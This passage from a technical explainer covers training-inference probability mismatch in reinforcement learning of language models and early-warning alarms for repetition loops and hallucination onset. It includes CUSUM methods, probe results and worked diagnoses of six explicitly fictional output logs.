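If the odds differ by a factor of three, a token with p = 0.1 has a ratio of 2.8, while one with p = 0.99 has a ratio of 1.02. The spread of the measured ε changed by less than a factor of two while 1 − p varied over six orders of magnitude, so ε hardly depended on the model's confidence.

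The mismatch can shrink as the model becomes more certain and grow as entropy rises, even when the software is no better or worse. Plotting ε alongside the KL divergence helps to distinguish a change in how well the programs agree from a change in the model's confidence.

### One bad token in a long answer

Meituan's technical report *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes a failure that began with a few tokens while the company was using GRPO to train a model to answer questions about images. As training went on, entropy and mismatch both rose, and the answers filled with garbled text.

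In the affected answers, a single token could have a probability above 0.4 in the generating program and only about 0.01 in the training program. For the other tokens in the same answer, the two programs' probabilities differed by about 0.001 on average. The team attributes the problem to a feedback loop. A token that should almost never appear gets into an answer and makes the text after it unreliable. Training on that answer can make the token more probable, which leads to more garbled answers.

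Averaging over an answer hides a large difference at a single token, especially when the answer is long. Suppose one token's probability differs by 0.39 (0.4 versus 0.01) in a 1,000-token answer, and the probabilities of the other 999 tokens each differ by 0.001. The average difference is then 0.0014 instead of 0.001. In log terms, the one token contributes log₂(0.4/0.01), or 5.3 bits, which adds only 0.005 bits per token when averaged over the whole answer.

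Truncated importance sampling delayed the explosion by only a few steps, probably because the garbled text after the bad token can still enter the update at nearly full weight. The ratio for the bad token is 0.01/0.4, or 0.025, so the correction removes almost all of that token's own contribution. But a token-level ratio doesn't correct the prefix of the tokens that follow.

The team therefore used two filters to discard whole answers. One removed any answer in which at least one token's probability differed between the two programs by more than a fixed threshold. The other removed answers whose entropy was more than a set number of standard deviations above the batch average. Rewards then rose steadily, though the report doesn't separate the effects of the two filters. A threshold on the absolute difference can also miss large relative differences between small probabilities. For example,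 a token's probabilities of 0.01 in one program and 0.0001 in the other differ by less than 0.01, although their ratio is 100.

According to the report, such tokens frequently trigger the failure, but its plots show entropy, gradient size and the number of badly mismatched answers rising together. Since higher entropy also widens the mismatch, we can't tell from the plots which came first.

### Is mismatch the cause or a symptom?

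The most direct test removes the gap and changes nothing else. VeXact is a generating program that uses the same model code and kernels as the training program and always adds numbers in the same order, so its log probabilities match the training program's bit for bit.

The first VeXact experiment trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts, on mathematics with a simple algorithm that uses each batch of answers for only one update. With vLLM, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the score on AIME 2024 problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which has no experts to route between, was also less stable with vLLM.

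They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, which makes several updates from each batch and divides each token's new probability by its old one. The old probability can come from either the training program or the generating program. When it came from the training program, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and then fell to nearly zero after step 1,665. When it came from the generating program, the reward fell once, to about 0.4. With VeXact, the reward stayed at about 0.93. VeXact also did better in tests with other random seeds, a second dataset and a Llama model, although all of them involved mathematics.

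In the run that collapsed completely, the logged KL estimates stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. These estimates compared the training program's new probabilities with its own old ones and did not use the generating program's probabilities. For the bad token in *LongCat-Next*, such a comparison would start at 0.01/0.01, a ratio of 1. An engineer should check which two distributions a flat KL curve compares before relying on it.

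Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, argue that mismatch is mainly an optimization problem. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems. Around step 300, accuracy collapsed and mismatch began to grow. The gradients had also been getting larger, which they read as a sign of growing noise. Cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, from one millionth to one ten-millionth kept the mismatch small, although the two programs had not changed.

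A learning rate that low from the start would slow down learning, so the researchers used a jump in answer length as the signal to begin lowering it. The average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100, some 200 steps before the collapse. They also derived an upper bound on the error in the update that grows with the square of the answer length, so tripling the length raises the bound ninefold. Their method starts at 1.8 times the step at which the jump occurred and repeatedly halves the learning rate until it reaches a tenth of its original value. This stabilized both the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models and kept their entropy higher.

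One weakness is that the paper's measure of mismatch adds up log probabilities over the whole answer before comparing the programs, so longer answers can raise it even if the gap per token stays the same.

The two results are compatible. VeXact shows that runs that collapse with a gap can stay stable without one, so the gap is more than a by-product of unstable training. Zhang and colleagues show that the gap does less harm when the updates are small. A feedback loop would explain both results. The gap would distort the updates, and the distorted updates would move the weights to a region where rounding produces a larger gap. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize the second half of this loop. Testing it would require running the same model with and without the gap at both learning rates.

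### What the corrections can repair

Yu and colleagues accept some gap and try to improve the correction for it. Full importance sampling is right on average, but in a trained mixture-of-experts model, the quantity that limits its error was more than 20 times as large as with no correction. Almost all the variance came from tokens with an importance ratio above 1.

A fixed cap controls the variance but mostly affects tokens about which the model is uncertain, since their ratios move furthest. Calibrated importance sampling, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, uses a cap that depends on confidence:

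weight = min[k, 1 + λ(1 − p)]

At their setting of λ = 2.3, the cap is 3.07 for a token with p = 0.1 and 1.02 for one with p = 0.99. They tested it by training three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics problems and averaging accuracy over five test sets and three random seeds. These are the results for Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9% |
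| No correction | 31.0% |
| 16-bit format with finer precision (FP16) | 31.0% |
| Fixed cap of 2 | 31.4% |
| Full importance sampling | 32.5% |
| IcePop, which drops tokens with extreme ratios | 34.2% |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.8% |

The new method also had the highest average on the other two models, but its lead over IcePop here is small given only three seeds. The uncorrected run improved on the starting model, so in this setting the gap reduced accuracy without causing a collapse.

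Using the wrong correction hurt accuracy far more than using none. A fixed cap of 1.13 left accuracy at 8.9 percent. Raising the weights of tokens with very low ratios, in addition to capping the high ones, left it at 6.0 percent. The second result is consistent with the failure in *LongCat-Next*, where the same change would raise the bad token's weight from 0.025 to about 0.5.

Results for truncated importance sampling vary between studies, and differences in the size and type of gap may explain much of the variation. In the VeXact tests, a token-level cap combined with discarding badly mismatched answers came close to the zero-mismatch run. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the token-level cap was the only form of importance sampling that prevented collapse, and most of the other forms ended in a worse collapse.

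The largest gaps come from generating text with an approximation. In sparse attention, the model consults only a selected part of the prefix for each new token, which speeds up long answers. Zhou, Sadhukhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparrow*, generated answers of up to 37,000 tokens this way and computed the updates with full attention. They measured agreement with the acceptance rate, which adds up the smaller of the two programs' probabilities over the vocabulary:

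acceptance rate = Σ min[π(v), μ(v)]

The rate is 1 if the distributions are equal and 0 if they don't overlap. On Qwen3-1.7B, a run with an average rate of 0.977 was stable, while one with 0.968 collapsed. In both runs, the distributions were almost identical for most tokens, so the averages barely differed. If 90 percent of tokens had a rate of 1, the other 10 percent would average 0.77 in the stable run and 0.68 in the collapsed run.

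Zhou and colleagues therefore tracked the fifth percentile, the value that 5 percent of tokens fall below. Training matched full attention when this value stayed at about 0.86 throughout the answer. Keeping it there required attending to more of the prefix as the answer grew. The same threshold worked for models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, all from the Qwen3 family, and for a programming task. Generation was 1.5 to 2.4 times as fast.

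When attention was too sparse, neither truncated importance sampling nor a rejection method prevented the collapse. These corrections can handle a generating program whose weights are 64 updates old, but the KL divergence between the programs was orders of magnitude larger than in that case. Low scores weren't the main cause, because keeping the best 8 of every 16 answers raised the average reward above that of full attention and the trained model still did worse. With full attention, truncated importance sampling was enough to prevent a crash at 37,000 tokens.

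The fifth percentile would miss the failure in *LongCat-Next*, because one bad token in 1,000 hardly changes it. An engineer should plot the mean, the fifth percentile and the worst token in each answer, since each can reveal a gap the other two miss.

### Which curve moves first

The order of events differs between failures, and some of the most useful early signs are not entropy or KL divergence at all.

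| Failure | Early sign | What can look normal |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy collapse | Entropy heads towards zero and more groups have identical scores | Mismatch, KL divergence from the start, average accuracy |
| Mismatch hidden by the training program's own old probabilities | Reward falls | KL divergence between successive versions in the training program |
| Mismatch that grows with answer length | Answers suddenly become longer | Accuracy, for about 200 steps in one run |
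| Entropy explosion with garbled tokens | Large gaps at single tokens, with entropy and gradient size rising at about the same time | Average gap per answer |
| Generation that is too sparse | Fifth percentile of the acceptance rate is low | Average acceptance rate |

Changes in answer length can accompany collapse, but they are ambiguous. Answer length jumped before the collapse in the runs by Zhang and colleagues, but fell as training collapsed under very sparse attention. Longer answers can also be a sign that the model has learned to work through harder problems, so a jump is a reason to look at mismatch but isn't enough to diagnose a failure.

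A steady rise in KL divergence from the start of training is normal, because a model can't learn without moving away from its initial predictions. An early fall in entropy is harmless if it levels off and the model, given several attempts at each test problem, still solves as many of them at least once as it did before. Entropy can also shift when the prompts change. For example, if training moves from easy problems to hard ones, entropy may rise without any change in how the model responds to a given problem.

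A small, steady mismatch near the floor needs no action. Zhou and colleagues found that the fifth percentile at a given sparsity was almost the same at iteration 1 and iteration 550 of a stable run, so a lasting change in mismatch is worth investigating. Replaying a fixed set of stored answers through both programs at regular intervals removes the effect of answer length and prompt choice. If the mismatch stays level on those answers but grows on new ones, the new text is more likely the cause. If it grows on both, the cause is probably the changing weights or the software.

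## Setting an alarm and measuring how early it fires

An alarm computes a score while the model writes, such as the mean entropy over a window, and fires when the score crosses a threshold. Engineers can use one for three purposes:

- Classification gives a verdict on a finished output.
- Detection shows that a failure is already under way.
- Early warning comes before the onset, the first token of the failure, while the software still has time to prevent it.

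A score that classifies finished outputs almost perfectly may give no advance warning. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori et al., 2026) therefore proposes PREWARN, a procedure that measures when an alarm fires relative to the onset of failure.

### Setting the threshold

1. Generate several outputs for each prompt. Label each output as healthy or failed, and mark the onset of every failure.
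2. Split the prompts into a validation set and a test set, keeping all outputs for the same prompt together.
3. Choose a false-alarm budget, the largest share of healthy outputs on which the alarm may fire.
4. Find the highest score in each healthy validation output, and choose the lowest threshold that stays within the budget. With 1,000 healthy outputs and a budget of 5 percent, the threshold lies just above the 51st-highest of these scores.
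5. Freeze the threshold and run the alarm on the test set. For each failed output, record the position of the first alarm minus the position of the onset.

Because the budget is counted in whole outputs, it already accounts for a long output having more chances to cross the threshold. When a missed failure is worse than a false alarm, as with harmful content, an engineer can set a budget for missed failures instead.

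An alarm can also fire before a failure begins just by luck, especially if failures tend to start late. De Negri and colleagues therefore compare each alarm with random alarms that flag each token with the same small probability and have the same false-alarm budget. An alarm gives real warning only to the extent that it outperforms these random alarms.

### Repetition loops in three models

De Negri and colleagues tested PREWARN on Apertus-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each model wrote ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts in mathematics, code, medicine and other subjects, at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. Each response had a limit of 4,096 tokens.

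A response counted as a loop only if it was still repeating when it reached that limit. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the responses that reached the limit and marked each loop's onset, which is the start of the passage that later repeats, before any repetition has occurred. Human reviewers read all of these responses in the test sets. They confirmed 97 to 99 percent of the loop labels and kept the marked onset in 74 to 92 percent of the confirmed cases.

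The researchers compared six simple rules with trained probes, which read the model's internal activations. One rule fires when a response reaches the token limit. Two average the model's raw entropy or surprisal over a window and fire when the average is low. The other three detect repetition in the text by measuring how often the latest phrase has already occurred, the share of repeated phrases in a window, or the share of repeated tokens.

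The table shows the results with false alarms limited to 5 percent. Each cell gives the share of loops caught, then the median position of the first alarm relative to the onset, in tokens. A negative number means the median first alarm came before the onset.

| Alarm | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit | 100%, +3,276 | 100%, +2,958 | 100%, +3,688 |
| Low entropy | 100%, +536 | 84%, +964 | 97%, +496 |
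| Low surprisal | 100%, +400 | 94%, +945 | 98%, +347 |
| Latest phrase repeated | 99%, +187 | 81%, +156 | 91%, +156 |
| Repeated phrases in window | 93%, +148 | 99%, +231 | 100%, +192 |
| Repeated tokens in window | 100%, +230 | 100%, +262 | 100%, +301 |
| Probe, model unchanged | 100%, −172 | 100%, −137 | 99%, +108 |
| Probe with adapted layers | 100%, −232 | 100%, −182 | 99%, +44 |

AUROC, the usual measure of a classifier, doesn't show most of these differences. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy output, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Apertus, low entropy has an AUROC of 0.997, and the length rule has 0.999. The length rule scores so high because every loop reaches the token limit and hardly any healthy response does, but it can't fire until the loop has used up all the remaining tokens.

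De Negri and colleagues showed the same problem by altering the scores of three probes on Apertus. When they kept only the highest score in each response, just 1 to 2 percent of first alarms came before the onset. When they shuffled each response's scores at random, the share rose to about 95 percent. AUROC stayed the same in both cases because it depends only on the value of the highest score in each response, not on where it occurs. Accuracy is no better a guide, because an alarm that never fires is right about 97 percent of the time on Apertus.

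### Why the entropy alarm is late

Low entropy did worse than random alarms as an early warning. On Apertus, its first alarm came before the onset in 11 percent of the loops it detected, compared with 25 percent for random alarms. This is expected from the feedback in a loop, because the model becomes certain only after tokens have started to repeat.

A longer window adds to the delay. For Apertus, the researchers' selection rule gave a window of 512 tokens, and the median alarm came 536 tokens after the onset, about when the loop had filled the window. Shorter windows can miss most of a loop. Healthy responses often contain 64 nearly certain tokens in a row, so a 64-token window needs a threshold close to zero entropy to stay within the budget. With a budget of 1 percent, a 64-token window flagged less than 2 percent of loop tokens on Apertus, while a 256-token window flagged 67 percent.

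Loops were even harder to detect in Llama's text. No window length worked well at the 1 percent budget, and the selected one caught only 19 percent of loops. A likely reason is that Llama predicts long stretches of healthy text with almost as much certainty as it predicts loops.

All three text rules had an earlier median alarm than entropy on every model. On Apertus, the rule that counts repeats of the latest phrase also produced fewer false alarms, firing on 3.2 percent of healthy responses compared with 6.2 percent for entropy. A text rule is therefore the better first check for exact repetition loops, with entropy as supporting evidence. The comparison doesn't cover drift or loops that repeat an idea in new words.

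### Probes that fire before the loop

A linear probe multiplies the activations at one layer by learned weights and adds up the results. De Negri and colleagues trained theirs to give high scores starting 256 tokens before the onset. The basic version reads activations that the model already computes, so it adds almost no computation. The adapted version also trains small adjustments to the layers below. The software has to run these in a second pass because the model itself must stay unchanged.

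On Apertus, the basic probe's first alarm came before the onset in 66 percent of the loops it caught. On Llama it did so in 59 percent, compared with 34 percent for random alarms, and on Mistral in only 26 percent, compared with 17 percent for random alarms. The Mistral probes flagged about the same share of tokens just before the onset as they did much earlier, so they gave no clear warning of an approaching loop, though they remain useful for detection on this model.

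The false-alarm budget strongly affects how much warning an engineer gets. These are the basic probe's median first alarms at three budgets:

| Budget | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +38 | +250 | +300 |
| 5% | −172 | −137 | +108 |
| 10% | −253 | −368 | +57 |

At a budget of 1 percent, the typical warning disappears on every model. Requiring 16 or 64 consecutive flagged tokens to trigger the alarm, with a new threshold to match, didn't make the first alarm come earlier.

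The warnings also transferred poorly to new kinds of prompt. On competitive programming and medical questions, which the researchers had left out of training, the share of early first alarms fell to 46 percent on Apertus, 20 percent on Llama and 12 percent on Mistral. The original signal may have partly reflected response length, because on Apertus and Llama the loops usually began after a healthy response would have ended. The researchers didn't test whether the probes can distinguish a failure from repetition the user asked for.

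### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

A moving average gives equal weight to everything in its window and forgets everything before it. The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the latest score, and k is a reference value between the score's average when the model is healthy and its average during a failure. The total tends to rise during a failure and fall otherwise. It can't go below zero, so a long healthy stretch doesn't delay a later alarm. The alarm fires when the total reaches a threshold h.

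To detect low entropy, an engineer can add 0.5 bits minus the entropy at each position. In this short run, h is 2 bits and a loop begins at token 6:

| Token | Entropy, bits | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | +0.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.4 | −1.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.3 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.1 | +0.4 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.0 | +0.5 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 0.1 | +0.4 | 1.5 |
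| 9 | 0.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 (alarm) |

The uncertain token at position 4 cancels the total from two ordinary certain tokens. A real threshold has to be much higher, because healthy text often has four near-certain tokens in a row. If h were 100 bits and the total rose by 0.45 bits per token, the alarm would fire about 220 tokens into the loop.

CUSUM works best when each increment is the log ratio of the score's probability during a failure to its probability in healthy text. The average increment after the onset is then a KL divergence, which sets a limit on how fast any alarm can be. If an alarm fires falsely once in γ healthy tokens on average, and successive scores are independent, its average delay for large γ is at least about

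log₂ γ / KL(after onset, before onset)

Suppose healthy tokens come from the toy distribution, and a collapse then puts a probability of 0.997 on the first token. The KL divergence from the collapsed distribution to the healthy one is 0.97 bits. An alarm that uses only the chosen tokens and fires falsely once in a million tokens needs about 21 tokens to detect the collapse. If the collapse instead puts that probability on the fourth token, the divergence is 2.96 bits and the alarm needs about 7 tokens.

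*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies this limit to passages in which a model makes things up. The test used 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a data set in which people marked the made-up passages. Each token had 33 measurements, including its log probability. Itkin estimated the KL divergence between made-up and faithful tokens at 3.5 nats, which gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens if the alarm fires falsely once in 100 tokens.

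That limit on false alarms is loose. The answers averaged about 120 tokens, so if false alarms were independent, about 70 percent of faithful answers would set off at least one. Limiting false alarms to 1 percent of answers would raise the minimum delay to about 2.7 tokens.

Real detectors were far slower than the limit. The fastest, a recurrent neural network whose scores fed a CUSUM, caught only 24 percent of onsets and took an average of 11.5 tokens to detect those. Made-up passages averaged about 11 tokens, so many would end before the alarm. A simpler classifier that scored each token separately caught 40 percent of onsets but took 17.9 tokens. When Itkin counted each missed onset as a delay lasting until the end of the answer, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

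Most of the improvement over a basic linear classifier came from better scores for individual tokens. Adding a CUSUM to the linear classifier saved only 4.5 tokens. Itkin found that the network's scores carried just 0.78 of the available 3.5 nats per token. Multiplying all the scores by a constant can't recover the rest, because the threshold then has to rise by the same factor. De Negri and colleagues point out that Itkin counts an alarm before the onset as a miss, which makes the comparison with PREWARN difficult.

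### CUSUM alarms for reasoning models

Duan and colleagues used a CUSUM to predict statement loops in reasoning models. They score each sentence by its average activation, using the linear classifier that separates looping from normal activations. The reference value k is the average score in outputs without loops. The alarm fires only after the CUSUM has stayed above the threshold for several sentences in a row.

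Across eight models, the alarm fired before the first exact repetition in 64 to 76 percent of loops. In those cases, it fired an average of 1,306 to 1,872 tokens early, depending on the model. But it also fired on 24 to 34 percent of normal outputs. Without the requirement for several sentences in a row, the alarm predicted 72 to 86 percent of loops, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 40 and 62 percent.

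The two studies measured different things, so these leads, which look much longer, aren't directly comparable with those of the PREWARN probes. Duan and colleagues averaged only over loops they had predicted in time, allowed far more false alarms, and used greedy decoding on problems likely to cause loops. They set the onset at the start of exact repetition, which comes later than the first copy of the repeated passage. They didn't compare the detector with random alarms, so some of the early alarms may have been luck.

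*CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with its weights stored in 4 bits. The alarm scores windows of 64 tokens, each starting 32 tokens after the last. The score combines entropy, surprisal, repeated phrases, sudden changes in entropy and, with the most weight, rising confidence in repeated phrases.

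For each window, the software finds q, the share of reference windows at a similar position that scored at least as high. It then adds this amount to the CUSUM:

ln [average of g × q^(g − 1)], for g = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7

A window with q = 0.5 lowers the total by 0.58, and one with q = 0.01 raises it by 1.69. The threshold for MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, was 11.4, so seven windows in a row at q = 0.01, spanning 256 tokens, would set off the alarm. The threshold for the harder Omni-MATH problems was 47.7, and reaching it would take 29 such windows, or 960 tokens.

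The false-alarm rate at the MATH-500 threshold is uncertain. The alarm fired on 3 of 62 healthy outputs, or 4.8 percent, but with so few outputs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 13.5 percent. Ettifouri and colleagues describe the threshold as an empirical setting without a theoretical guarantee, because overlapping windows aren't independent.

### How many alarms are real

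The share of alarms that are real depends on how common failures are. If a share b of outputs fail, the alarm catches a share d of them, and it fires on a share f of healthy outputs, then

share of alarms that are real = bd / [bd + (1 − b)f]

The main Apertus test set had about 3,650 responses, of which 116 were loops. The entropy alarm caught nearly all the loops, but it also fired on 6.2 percent of the roughly 3,530 healthy responses, which is about 219 false alarms. Only about one in three of the 335 alarms was real, despite an AUROC of 0.997, and about 13 of the 335 came before a loop started.

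| Alarm on Apertus | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real | Real alarms before onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy, 5% budget | 116 | 219 | 35% | 13 |
| Latest phrase repeated, 5% budget | 115 | 113 | 50% | 16 |
| Basic probe, 5% budget | 116 | 198 | 37% | 76 |
| Low entropy, 1% budget | 113 | 32 | 78% | 2 |

Reducing the budget to 1 percent makes most entropy alarms real, but the median one then comes 927 tokens after the onset.

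Loops were much rarer in the held-out programming and medical questions, where reviewers found 24 in about 12,000 Apertus responses. The entropy alarm's false-alarm rate also fell, to 1.2 percent, but only about one alarm in seven was real. For nine in ten alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.36 percent or less in the main test set and about 0.02 percent or less in the held-out one. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is that low, an engineer would need about 820 healthy outputs for the main-set limit and 13,500 for the held-out limit, even if none of them set off the alarm.

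This problem is hard to see in tests with equal numbers of failed and healthy outputs. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Duan and colleagues' detector predicted 74 percent of loops and fired on 24 percent of normal outputs. In a balanced test, that is about one false alarm for every three early warnings. On AIME problems, where 6.7 percent of this model's outputs were loops, the same rates would give more than four false alarms for every early warning.

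### What to do when the alarm fires

Stopping the output is the simplest response to an alarm and always ends a loop. It saves computation even if the alarm is late. The median Apertus loop began around token 820, so stopping it 536 tokens later would still avoid roughly 2,700 tokens of repetition. But the user doesn't get a complete answer, and a false alarm cuts off a good one. When only one entropy alarm in three is real, the software should check the text for repetition before stopping.

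A gentler option is to insert an instruction such as "Conclude now and provide the answer." Duan and colleagues tried this on 50 numerical and 50 statement loops per model. They counted a success when the model finished its reasoning within a token limit, whether or not its answer was correct. On statement loops, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B finished 80 percent of the time when they waited for the repetition before inserting the instruction and 88 percent when they inserted it at the early alarm, a difference of only four outputs out of 50.

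Regenerating the passage can produce a better answer, but the evidence for doing so automatically is mixed. When Ettifouri and colleagues' alarm fires, their system returns to a point before the trouble seems to have started, restores the model's stored state, and generates again with a temperature of 0.6, a repetition penalty and a ban on suspect phrases. On MATH-500, this raised accuracy from 54.7 to 56.4 percent over three runs of 500 problems and used 5 percent more tokens. It corrected 53 wrong answers and made 28 correct answers wrong. Intervening in the same way at random points gave 54.6 percent accuracy, although those interventions were less frequent.

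The alarm fired on 339 of those 1,500 outputs, but only two of the original outputs had reached the 20,000-token limit, so almost none of the gain can have come from breaking endless loops. On Omni-MATH, the alarm fired on under 5 percent of outputs, and accuracy was 16.6 percent with the alarm and 16.7 percent without it.

In one of the MATH-500 runs, they also tested parts of the method separately:

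| Action after an alarm | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2% |
| Go back, keep the same settings | 54.0% |
| Go back and lower the temperature | 54.8% |
| Go back and add a repetition penalty | 52.2% |
| Go back and ban suspect phrases | 55.4% |
| Go back and apply all three changes | 56.2% |
| Same, but always go back 1,024 tokens | 56.8% |

One percentage point is only five problems here, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Only the repetition penalty, used on its own, did significantly worse than the full method. Generating five complete answers and choosing the most common one reached 70.0 percent, but used nearly five times as many tokens as the full method.

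Raising the temperature, the usual remedy for loops, doesn't work for every model. Duan and colleagues measured the share of LoopBench outputs that looped at three temperatures:

| Model | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92% | 62% | 19% |
| QwQ-32B | 46% | 30% | 20% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53% | 41% | 48% |

For Phi-4-reasoning, statement loops fell from 33 percent at the lowest temperature to 9 percent at the highest, while numerical loops rose from 20 to 39 percent. The higher settings also let the sampler choose from more tokens, so temperature may not explain the whole change. Like Pipis and colleagues, Duan and colleagues set the temperature for the whole output, so neither group tested raising it only after an alarm.

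There is also no direct test yet of whether the PREWARN probes' warnings help. De Negri and colleagues released the probes with thresholds for all three budgets but haven't used them to stop, resample or steer an output before a loop begins.

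## Diagnosing six output logs

After an alarm fires, the engineer has to find the cause. Entropy, excess surprisal and replay divergence can each look normal in at least one kind of failure, so this takes several checks in a sensible order.

### The order of the checks

1. Check the log itself. Leave out any tokens that the software inserted, and make sure that the recorded probabilities are the ones the sampler used.
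2. Compare mean surprisal with mean entropy. If chance can't explain the difference, the tokens did not come from the recorded distribution.
3. Look for windows where the raw entropy is near zero. Search their text for repetition, and read the prompt to see whether the task calls for it.
4. Replay the tokens through a trusted copy of the model. A KL divergence well above the floor means that the served probabilities are faulty.
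5. Compare the entropy at each position with that of healthy outputs from similar prompts. A rise that persists suggests drift.
6. If all of this is normal, treat any improbable tokens as chance.

The engineer replays the log before comparing it with healthy outputs because a software fault can also raise entropy and could be mistaken for a model failure. One abnormal result doesn't rule out a second problem, since a wrong token from a faulty server could start a repetition loop.

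### Six invented logs

The six logs below are fictional. Each covers 400 tokens from a model whose healthy outputs have a mean entropy of 1.5 bits. The sampler uses temperature 1 and no truncation, so the raw and sampling distributions are the same. In healthy logs, the difference between mean surprisal and mean entropy has a standard deviation of 0.1 bits, which corresponds to a per-token standard deviation of 2 bits (0.1 × √400).

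| Log | Mean entropy, bits | Mean surprisal, bits | Deciding check | Misleading measure | Diagnosis | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.53 | Small excess, normal continuation | Surprisal of one token (14 bits) | Chance | None |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Same phrase 20 times, not requested | Excess surprisal (normal) | Repetition loop | Stop and go back to before the loop |
| 3 | 0.05, then 1.5 | 0.05, then 1.5 | Text matches the prompt, entropy recovers | Entropy (near zero) | Justified certainty | Let it continue |
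| 4 | 1.50 | 2.10 | Excess of 6 standard deviations | Entropy (normal) | Tokens not drawn from the recorded distribution | Check the settings and sampler |
| 5 | 1.5 rising to 4.5 | Follows entropy | Healthy outputs stay near 1.5 | Excess surprisal (normal) | Drift | Regenerate from the last normal window |
| 6 | 1.50 | 1.50 | Replay divergence of 0.8 bits, floor of 0.001 | Entropy and excess surprisal (both normal) | Faulty probabilities | Take the server out of service |

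### Logs 1 and 4: improbable tokens

Log 1 contains one token with a surprisal of 14 bits, or a probability of about 1 in 16,000, but that token alone doesn't show that the model failed. The log's mean surprisal is just 0.03 bits above the entropy, or 0.3 standard deviations, and the rare token accounts for all of the difference. If the entropy at its position was 1.5 bits, its surprisal was 12.5 bits higher, which averages to 0.031 bits per token over the whole log.

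If tokens this rare have a combined probability of 0.1 percent at each position, a third of healthy logs will contain at least one. A rare token can make the rest of an output go wrong, but here entropy and surprisal stay near 1.5 bits in the text that follows, so there is nothing to fix. The engineer should investigate only if such tokens keep appearing, because ten logs in a row would each contain one by chance only about once in 65,000 times.

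Log 4's mean surprisal is 0.6 bits, or 6 standard deviations, above its entropy, which is far too much to be chance. The entropy itself is normal, so a chart of entropy alone would show no problem. A chart of surprisal alone would suggest drift, but drift usually raises entropy too.

The next step is to plot where the 240 bits of excess build up. A steady excess of 0.6 bits per token suggests that the software sampled at one temperature and recorded probabilities at another. If the software inserted an 80-token search result with 4.5 bits of surprisal and 1.5 bits of entropy per token, the same 240 bits would build up in one place, and removing those tokens would bring the score back to normal. If neither explanation fits, the engineer should count how often the sampler picks tokens of each recorded probability.

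Replaying the raw distributions alone might not reveal anything wrong with Log 4. Karvonen and colleagues describe a similar gap in methods that check a model's internal activations. These methods don't check whether the model's sampler produced the text, so a dishonest provider could write any text, run the model on it and pass.

### Logs 2 and 3: two kinds of certainty

Log 2 consists of 20 copies of a 20-token phrase that first appeared just before the log begins. Its total surprisal is 8.0 bits and its total entropy is 9.7 bits. The recorded variances give a standard deviation of 3.3 bits for the total, far less than the 40 bits of a normal log. The excess is therefore −0.5 standard deviations, so the loop passes the test. Its low perplexity would even make it look like an excellent output.

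A copy's surprisal also gives the model's chance of completing it, which shows how hard the loop is to leave. In Log 2, the first copy has a surprisal of 2 bits, and each later copy has three-quarters the surprisal of the one before. The chance of completing a copy therefore rises from 25 percent for the first to 99.4 percent for the last. If it stayed at 99.4 percent, the loop would continue for about 170 more copies on average, or 3,400 tokens.

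With top-p sampling at 0.95, the model would be unable to leave the loop from the 13th copy on. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, measured how often this happens by repeating sentences and other short passages up to 200 times in prefixes given to eleven open models. With top-p at 0.9, leaving the loop was impossible during the last ten repetitions for 71 to 100 percent of the passages, depending on the model. Without truncation, it was still possible for every passage.

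Since nothing in the prompt asks for the repetition, the engineer should stop the output, go back to a point before the loop and generate again, then check the new text for looser repetition. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) returned GPT-2 to the first token of each loop and resampled at a temperature of 0.5. This removed every exact loop, but 91 percent of the outputs still repeated more four-token phrases than 95 percent of human passages did. Farid attributes this to a cause that remains in the prefix, so going back further may help.

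In Log 3, the model copies a function from the prompt for 300 tokens at 0.05 bits each, then returns to 1.5 bits per token for the last 100. This would trigger an alarm set at 0.5 bits over 64-token windows. But the model copies the code only once, from beginning to end, and entropy recovers when the function ends. Two tokens that differ from the original account for 13 of the 15 bits of surprisal in the copied part. The engineer should check whether these are corrections or copying errors, and otherwise let the output continue.

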